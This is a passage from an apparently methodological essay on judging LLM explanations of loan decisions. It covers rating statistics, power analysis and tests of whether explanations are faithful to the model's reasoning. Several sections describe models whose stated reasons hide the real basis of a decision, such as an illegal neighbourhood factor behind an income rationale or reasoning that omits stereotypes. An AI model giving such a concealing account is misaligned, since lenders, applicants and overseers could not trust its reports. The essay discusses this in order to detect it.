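Radiology has the same problem when several doctors read the same scans to compare two imaging methods. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for a conclusion about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed, which limits the conclusion to those readers. In their example, an 80% chance of detecting a given difference requires 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even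 2,000 cases are not enough. With five readers, 126 cases are enough if the conclusion covers only those five.

Many studies fall short of this advice. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of 79 studies, found a median of four observers per study, and only ten of the studies justified their sample size. But larger panels are possible. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a Singapore study that cites the four-reader advice, used 17 radiologists and 500 cases.

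The mortgage result therefore supports a claim about three particular professionals. It is reasonable to expect others to agree with them, but only because of what we know about the trade, since the p-value doesn't cover other professionals.

### An inconsistency in the published tests

Cheng and colleagues also report a t-test for each dimension, and their table gives the number of observations as 30. A paired t-test on thirty differences has 29 degrees of freedom, which is the number of differences minus one. The published values of t and p do not fit that number:

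| Dimension | Gain | t | Published p | p with 29 degrees of freedom | 95% interval with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk relevance | 1.0 | 2.466 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Decision appropriateness | 1.7 | 3.258 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| Explainability | 1.2 | 3.182 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.4 to 2.0 |

All three published p-values fit about 15 degrees of freedom. An unpaired test on thirty scores per model does not fit either, because t would have to be at least 3.5. Scores from 1 to 5 that average 2.2 and 3.9 cannot vary enough to make it smaller.

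The averages are also unusual because all six are exact multiples of 0.1, such as 3.400 and 2.200, even though the table prints them to three decimals. Ten ratings per model would always give multiples of 0.1. Thirty ratings would give one about a third of the time, so the chance of all six averages being multiples of 0.1 would be roughly 1 in 700.

Cheng and colleagues do not explain the mismatch, and the published figures do not show how it arose. All three differences are significant at the 5% level with either 15 or 29 degrees of freedom, so the mismatch does not overturn the results. But a reader cannot tell which ratings went into the tests, and the intervals in the table are wide. The gain in risk relevance could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost two points.

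### Paired tests and ordinal mixed models

The simplest sound analysis compares the two models file by file. For each file, the researcher subtracts the baseline's score from the tuned model's and averages this difference over the raters. With f files, an average difference D and a standard deviation s between files,

t = D / (s / √f)

with f − 1 degrees of freedom. Ten shared files give ten differences, however many people read them. Pairing helps because a confusing file tends to lower both models' scores, and the subtraction removes that shared effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors whenever two models answer the same questions.

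A sign test counts the files on which each model scored higher and leaves out ties. It assumes nothing about the size of the steps on the scale, but it detects fewer real differences because it treats a narrow win and a large one alike.

Neither test allows for raters who differ in how much they favour the tuned model. An ordinal mixed model does. Steen and Markert recommend a version that, for two models, comes to

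log(P(Y ≤ c) / P(Y > c)) = μ_c − (βx + aᵢ + bᵢx + gⱼ + hⱼx)

Y is the score that rater i gives to an explanation of file j, and x is 1 for the tuned model and 0 for the baseline. The thresholds μ_c mark the boundaries between neighbouring scores. β is the tuned model's advantage for an average rater and file, which is what the researcher wants to know. The other terms are random effects, which vary around zero:

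- aᵢ is how generous the rater is
- bᵢ is how much more than average the rater favours the tuned model
- gⱼ is how easy the file is to explain well
- hⱼ is how much the file favours the tuned model

Suppose the threshold between 3 and 4 is 1 and β is 1.5. For an average rater and file, the chance of a 4 or 5 is 27% for the baseline and 62% for the tuned model.

An analysis can easily include generosity but leave out bᵢ and hⱼ. It then corrects for differences in generosity, which already cancel out when everyone scores both models, and ignores the differences in preference that cause false positives. Leaving out the files' effects is just as bad. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), a paper on psychology experiments, warns that the false-positive rate can then rise towards 100% as researchers add participants, because they become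 more certain about a few unusual items.

With three raters, the software has almost no data for estimating how much bᵢ varies. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022) discusses a common rule that a random effect needs at least five groups. In its simulations, having fewer groups did little harm to estimates of the other effects. This is only partly reassuring here, because the uncertainty about β for the whole profession depends directly on how much raters' preferences vary. For a study the size of the mortgage one, it is more honest to treat the raters as fixed and limit the claim to them.

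Researchers can also use the simple and complex methods together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 expert scientists, compared human and AI reviews paper by paper and then checked the results with a mixed model.

### Whether to average the scores

Averaging treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. On the risk relevance scale proposed earlier, an explanation moves from 2 to 3 by adding a main factor, but from 4 to 5 just by dropping some minor ones.

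The size of the steps between ratings can decide which model wins. If the baseline gets two 3s and the tuned model gets a 2 and a 5, the tuned model has the higher average, 3.5 to 3.0. But if a lender considers a missing main factor so serious that a 2 should be worth 0, the same ratings put the baseline ahead, 3.0 to 2.5.

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviews this dispute, which has lasted almost a century. Rensis Likert, who invented the format, added up or averaged answers to several related questions. Critics say that averaging cannot turn ordered categories into true measurements, and defenders say that ordinary tests are robust enough. Researchers agree more widely that they should not use such tests on single questions, and the mortgage study has only one question for each dimension.

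In practice, however, researchers often treat ordered scores as true measurements. Syiem and Velloso found this in 319 of 527 tests, across 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Some of the researchers may not have realised they were doing it. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, depends on the size of the steps between scores because it subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences, yet it has a reputation as the safe choice for such data.

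Ordinal models avoid this problem, but the one above assumes that the tuned model's advantage is the same at every threshold. The ordinal model's results are also harder to explain to a lender than a one-point gain.

A researcher can check whether the spacing between rating steps affects which AI model has the higher average, without fitting a statistical model. For each AI model, the researcher calculates the share of scores that are at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. If the tuned model has the higher share at every cut-off, it has the higher average under any spacing. If it leads at some cut-offs and trails at others, the result depends on the spacing, and the researcher should report that. The check describes only the scores collected, so it does not replace a significance test. When the averages and an ordinal model agree, as they did for the expert ratings in *Distinct Profiles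 of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), reporting averages does little harm.

### Several models and several dimensions

A study with more than two models can still ask experts to choose between two explanations at a time. The Bradley-Terry model, which *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) calls a classic tool for such comparisons, combines the choices into one ranking. It gives each model a strength θ and assumes that

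P(model A wins against model B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

The difference between two strengths is the logarithm of the odds of winning. In the mortgage study, the experts chose the tuned model over the baseline 80% of the time, which means odds of 4 to 1, or a difference of 1.39. Suppose they had also compared the tuned model with the version that only learned to imitate GPT-5, and chosen the tuned model 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). The imitating version should then beat the baseline with odds of 4 / 1.5 = 2.67 to 1, or 73% of the time. If the experts chose it over the baseline only 50% of the time, a single ranking would describe their preferences badly, perhaps because they value different things in different pairs.

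With only two models, Bradley-Terry adds no information beyond the share of wins. Like a simple count, the basic version treats all choices as independent, which is a problem when choices share a file or a rater.

More tests also mean more chances of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six tests was significant in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

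Testing several dimensions has the same effect. With three dimensions, Bonferroni would raise the mortgage study's p for risk relevance from 0.026 to 0.078. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. The results are 0.015, 0.015 and 0.026, so all three gains remain significant. Researchers should choose the correction before they see the data. They can avoid needing one by naming a single main dimension in advance.

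### More raters or more files

A power calculation shows how likely a planned study is to detect a real difference. When every rater scores both models on every file, the variance of the average gain is

R/r + F/f + E/(r × f)

where r is the number of raters and f the number of files. R is how much the gain varies between raters, F is how much it varies between files, and E is everything else. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study* (2024) identifies the same three sources of variation in experiments on speech.

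Suppose the tuned model's true advantage is half a point, with R = 0.1, F = 0.5 and E = 1. Most professionals would then see a gain of between −0.1 and 1.1 points over many files. These values are guesses, and a real study would estimate them from a pilot. The 2.4% that Borgohain and Mariathas found for differences in physicians' strictness cannot replace R, because R concerns preferences between models. The table gives the approximate chance of a significant result at the 5% level:

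| Raters | Files | Pairs scored | Claim about these raters | Claim about the profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 34% | 21% |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 92% | 34% |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 74% | 55% |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 45% | 42% |
| 8 | 40 | 320 | 97% | 81% |

For a claim about the three people already recruited, the researcher only needs more files. For a claim about the profession, 120 pairs give a much better chance of detecting an effect when they come from six raters than from three. With three raters, that chance stays at about a third however many files they read, because adding files does not reduce R/r. With ten files, it cannot exceed about 50% even with unlimited raters. *Power contours* (2019) makes this point about experiments in general. Eight raters and 40 files reach the usual target of 80%, which takes about 59 hours of professional time at 11 minutes per pair.

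Small studies that find a significant gain also tend to overstate it. With three raters and ten files, the result is usually significant only if the observed gain is at least 0.9 points. If the true gain is 0.5, a study that reaches significance will report nearly double that. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used variances from real rating data and concluded that even three raters and 100 texts are too few unless the true gain is about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The mortgage study's gains of 1.0 to 1.7 are larger than that, but they may be partly inflated for the same reason.

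Giving each rater different files increases statistical power for the same number of judgements. In the example, six raters with 20 files each would have a 65% chance of detecting the gain if they read 120 different files, compared with 55% if they all read the same 20. Steen and Markert also found this advantage. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating texts once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many texts twice.

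*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports the opposite, that using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each can be more reproducible. The findings probably differ because the researchers measure different things. Pandita and colleagues found that many ratings per item help most when the measure depends on the whole spread of human answers. A mortgage study compares two averages, so it works better if each expert rates different files, apart from a few shared ones to measure agreement.

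### What to publish

Steen and Markert looked at 95 human evaluations of summarisation systems, and only 26 described fully who had rated what. Besides the score counts and agreement figures listed earlier, a report on expert ratings should include:

- how many raters and files there were, and which rater scored which files
- how the researchers chose the sample size
- each rater's choices and average gain
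- the exact test, its degrees of freedom, and what counted as one observation
- a confidence interval for each gain, not only a p-value
- every dimension tested, and the correction for testing several
- whether the conclusion covers only these raters or the profession

Publishing the ratings themselves is better still. For the mortgage study, this would need a table of thirty rows, each listing the expert's letter, the file number, the order of the two explanations, the choice and six scores. Anyone could then see whether the experts shared files, how many of the 24 choices each expert made, and where the 15 degrees of freedom came from.

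## Whether high ratings mean faithful or useful explanations

Suppose a larger study repeated the mortgage result with twenty underwriters, matched decisions and texts of equal length. The developer would still need further tests, beyond the ratings, to conclude that the tuned model's explanations give its real reasons or that loan officers who read them will make better decisions.

### What a rater cannot see

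Suppose two models deny the same loan and give the same explanation: "Deny. Income of $5,000 a month is too low for these debts." The first model would have approved the loan at a higher income. The second denied it because of the minority share of the neighbourhood, and would have done so at any income. A loan officer who has only the file and the explanation sees the same information in both cases, and so has to give both explanations the same score. More experience doesn't help, because the difference shows only in the models' decisions on other files.

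Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also reject comparing the explanation with reasons written by an expert as a way around this problem. The comparison rewards the model for giving the reasons it should have had, but a faithful explanation of a bad decision has to give the bad reasons.

Another way to evaluate explanations is to check whether they help people make better decisions, but unfaithful explanations can do this too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the system's reasoning.

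They don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and kinds of input. A lender might find, for example, that a model's explanations are faithful for applicants with high debts but not for applicants whose files have missing figures.

### Changing a fact that the explanation names

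The most direct test is to change the fact in the file and run the model again. In the invented loan, the applicant earns $5,000 a month and would owe $2,750 a month in debt payments. To test the sentence about income, a researcher raises the income to $7,500. The debt ratio has to fall from 55% to 37% as well, or the file will contradict itself. The researcher then restores the original file and changes facts that the explanation doesn't mention. Language models can give different answers to the same file, so each version needs several runs. The two models might produce these results:

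| Version of the file | First model: approvals in 20 runs | Second model: approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Income $7,500, debt ratio 37% | 16 | 2 |
| Minority share 10% instead of 60% | 1 | 15 |
| Nearby homes 10 years old instead of 50 | 1 | 1 |

The first model's explanation passes. The second model's explanation cites a fact that hardly affects the model's decision and omits an illegal ground that does affect it. A lender needs to know this even if every underwriter rated the explanation 5.

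Real results are often harder to interpret. If the small down payment was also enough by itself for a denial, raising the income would not change the decision, even though income was one of the real reasons. The researcher would have to change both facts together. The test can also be too easy to pass, because income matters to almost any mortgage model. A model that wrote "income is too low" under every denial would often pass. A better check is whether the model cites income more often on files where changing the income changes its decision.

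*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) describes earlier tests of this kind, which found that explanations can be plausible and still miss the decisive evidence. It also reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that many such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which falls short of full faithfulness. The objection is fair, but consistency is a large part of what a lender needs. For example, an applicant who is turned down for low income and reapplies with a higher income should get a different answer.

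*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that existing tests are unsuitable for models that explain themselves, because the models' answers vary between runs and asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. Repeated runs and an identical prompt deal with much of this. Changing a detail that should not matter, such as the age of nearby homes, shows how much the decisions vary for no good reason.

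### Predicting the model's next decision

An explanation that describes how a model decides should help readers predict what the model will do with a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained their answers. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as predictors. Given a question, the model's answer and a similar second question, they predicted the model's answer to the second question, first without the explanation and then with it. Most of the second questions differed from the first in at most two facts and came from the same real datasets, which avoids cases such as patients with impossible combinations of traits.

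The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them. An increase from 70% to 79% gives 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although nothing in its first explanation suggested that it would.

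Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The researchers take the drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning, but about nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the swap. The models may reason so similarly that one can explain another, or any sensible account of a case may help a predictor. If the second explanation is right, most of the gain is weak evidence of faithfulness.

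The gain also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes, so a lender would have to run the test on mortgages. Loan officers could be the predictors, with one group seeing the explanations and another seeing only the decisions. The test files should include plenty on which the model and experienced underwriters disagree, because on the others officers can predict the model's decision by making their own.

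### Whether writing the explanation first makes it faithful

Cheng and colleagues' mortgage model writes its explanation after its hidden reasoning and before its decision. They argue that its explanations are not justifications after the fact, and state that the explanation "directly drives the decision".

This order lets the explanation influence the decision, but the model can still use the file and the hidden reasoning. If the hidden reasoning has already reached a denial, the explanation may only justify it. Training doesn't prevent this, because an attempt with the right decision earns the full reward whatever its explanation contains. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of faithfulness by design need to be verified like any others. Their example is attention, a component of language models that weights the words of the input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation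 until later studies cast doubt on that use.

There is also direct evidence that writing the reasoning before the answer is not enough to make it faithful. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found that models' step-by-step reasoning frequently justified answers based on a stereotype without mentioning the stereotype. Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning. They found that this varied with the task and the size of the model, and that the dependence was often weaker in larger models. The mortgage model is small, which is weak evidence that its answers depend on its reasoning.

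Cheng and colleagues could check their claim by changing the explanation before the model gives its decision. They would stop the model after it has written reasons to deny, replace them with equally fluent reasons to approve, and let it finish. If the decision changes, the explanation influences it. If the decision changes only when they also delete the hidden reasoning, the model had effectively decided before it began to explain. If the decision never changes, the model decides from the file.

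If changing the explanation changed the decision, that would prove only half of the claim. The minority share of the neighbourhood might lead the model to write an explanation about income and then deny the loan because of that explanation. It would determine the decision but conceal the reason behind it. Verifying the claim takes two tests, one that changes the file and one that changes the explanation. Neither needs human raters. The published evaluation covers accuracy, ratings, readability and politeness, none of which can show whether the claim is true.

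### Whether plausibility and faithfulness rise together

Two studies from late 2026 give reasons to doubt that more plausible explanations are usually more faithful. If they usually were, ratings could still be a rough guide to faithfulness.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers to recognise clothing in pictures with a misleading cue, such as a coloured square that usually appeared with one type of garment. One kind of training pushed the models' heat maps towards the garment, where a person would look, raising the share that fell on it by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the cue was made random, this training improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, so the models were still relying on the cue. Separate measures of faithfulness did not reliably improve either. Altering the training pictures worked better,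 improving accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average.

The training for the mortgage explanations had something in common with the training for the clothing heat maps, though the two kinds of explanation are very different. In its first stage of training, the mortgage model learned to reproduce GPT-5's explanations, which could teach it to write like a good underwriter without making it decide for the same reasons.

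In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) had language models explain a prediction model's estimates of whether people with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov had complete records for 307 people and hid the results of up to four expensive tests, such as a brain scan. Some explanations stated whether obtaining a missing test would change the estimate, which Kamalov could check by restoring the result and running the prediction model again. Under ordinary prompting, these statements were right in only 27% to 41% of cases. Adding a step that checked claims against the prediction model raised this to 69% for open-weight language models and 99.9% for a commercial one.

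The tuned model's explanation of the Ohio refinance contains a similar claim, that the income could not support the loan without further verified resources. An underwriter would endorse that kind of remark. To test whether it reflects how the model made its decision, a researcher could fill in a low debt-to-income ratio and see whether the model approves the loan.

Kamalov also cites an intensive-care study in which clinicians preferred written explanations that contained unsupported statements. A direct comparison of ratings and faithfulness is still needed. With 100 mortgage explanations, a researcher could correlate the experts' explainability scores with how much the approval rate changes when the facts cited in each explanation are altered.

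### Preferred explanations and better decisions

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested the second inference, that people decide well with explanations they like. They ran two online experiments with 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Every participant who saw explanations saw both kinds.

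In the first experiment, people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. This is a proxy task, an easier substitute for the real one. In the second, people judged the meal themselves with the help of the AI's recommendation and explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw explanations | 183 | 65 |
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
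| Trust out of 5, similar meals / ingredients | 3.55 / 3.40 | 3.44 / 3.68 |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, similar meals / ingredients | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |

The preference reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but were much worse at noticing the AI's mistakes with them (p = 0.01). When the AI was right, people did about equally well with both types of explanation (78% and 81%). Since the AI was right three times out of four, overall accuracy comes to about 74% and 73%. Reporting only overall accuracy would have missed the difference, so trials need to report results separately for right and wrong recommendations.

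Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal, because people have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer but can skim it when they are making a decision. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals again. Talking probably made them pay more attention to the explanations.

This is a problem for expert ratings because a professional has to study an explanation to score it, as in the proxy task, but a loan officer with forty files to process may not do so. Ratings could therefore be a poor guide even to which explanations loan officers will like at work. However, the participants were lay people recruited through Mechanical Turk, and an underwriter has more knowledge to check an explanation against.

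### Trials with clinicians

Medical researchers have measured professionals' decisions as well as their opinions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI support, and the other three saw diagnoses from GPT-4, now an old model. Of these three, one group saw little or no explanation with each diagnosis, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses, and one saw step-by-step reasoning.

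Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more often than those who saw an AI diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). But all the groups with AI found it about equally helpful, so a developer relying on their opinions would have had no reason to choose step-by-step reasoning over the other formats.

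It is less clear that the explanations themselves made the difference. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. That one extra correct case out of 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect on the cases where the AI's correctness was the same in every format, although it still came out ahead in an analysis that adjusted for correctness.

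In Spitzer and colleagues' study, when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 80% of the time with the list of five, 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. The list seems to have done harm, but step-by-step reasoning protected radiologists no better than the plain diagnosis, which gave almost no explanation. These results only partly support the researchers' belief that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot the AI's mistakes.

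Other trials disagree about whether explanations add anything to the AI's answer:

- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when a heat map accompanied it, a further gain that was not significant.
- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). But 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone.
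- *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) had clinicians diagnose genetic conditions from photographs of faces. They found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

The last result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on ratings. If professionals find explanations useful mainly when they already agree with the AI, high ratings may come from the cases where the explanation has the least to add.

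A lender could run a similar trial with its own loan officers. One group would see only the model's recommendation, and another would also see the explanation. A third could see the recommendation with a faulty explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this with clinicians, shuffling the reasons behind recommended insulin doses without telling them. If loan officers decide equally well with faulty reasons, they are not using the content of the explanations. The researcher should also deliberately include extra files that the model gets wrong, because a model that matches the lender on 84.5% of files would be wrong on only about six out of 40 chosen at random.

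### An endocrinologist who did not change any judgements

Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller test in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*. A senior endocrinologist judged patients' risk of type 2 diabetes from their last two clinical notes, then judged it again after reading a model's explanation of its own prediction. None of the judgements changed, and the researchers suggest that the explanations are not unduly persuasive.

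There is very little evidence that the model's explanations do not sway doctors. Chaturvedi and colleagues print four cases, and in two of them the doctor and the model already agreed, so the doctor had no reason to change the answer. A doctor who gives way to the model in half of all disagreements would still have a 25% chance of holding firm in the other two. The doctor had also committed to an answer before seeing the model's. In both disagreements the doctor was right and the model was wrong, so the doctor was right not to change the answer. Because no answer changed, the explanations also did not improve any decision.

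The doctor's comments are more informative than the unchanged judgements. One explanation listed "hypertriglyceridemia" (high blood fat) and supported it with a glucose reading. The doctor called this inaccurate and also questioned a concern about pseudoephedrine, a decongestant. In another case, the model rated a severely obese patient as low risk, but the doctor thought obesity and ethnicity should have counted for more.

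### Why ratings are still worth collecting

Those comments are a good argument for expert rating, because faithfulness tests would not have produced them. If the model relied on pseudoephedrine, an explanation that mentioned it would pass every faithfulness test, but only someone who knows diabetes would see that it is a poor reason.

A low score is often better evidence of an explanation's quality than a high one. For example, an explanation that gives the wrong debt ratio is faulty whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning, and a lender can reject it without further tests.

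Ratings also require fewer experts than decision trials. Three professionals can score 100 pairs of explanations in about 55 hours, while Spitzer and colleagues needed 101 radiologists to compare four conditions. A developer with five candidate models can use ratings to discard the ones that cite irrelevant or false reasons, then run a decision trial only on the one or two that remain.

Professionals may ignore a tool whose explanations they dislike. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* reports that clinicians accept AI results more readily when they can make sense of them, and Buçinca and colleagues agree that trust and preference may predict whether people pay attention to an AI. But adoption is only useful if the resulting decisions are sound. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people missed more of the AI's mistakes with the explanations they would have adopted.
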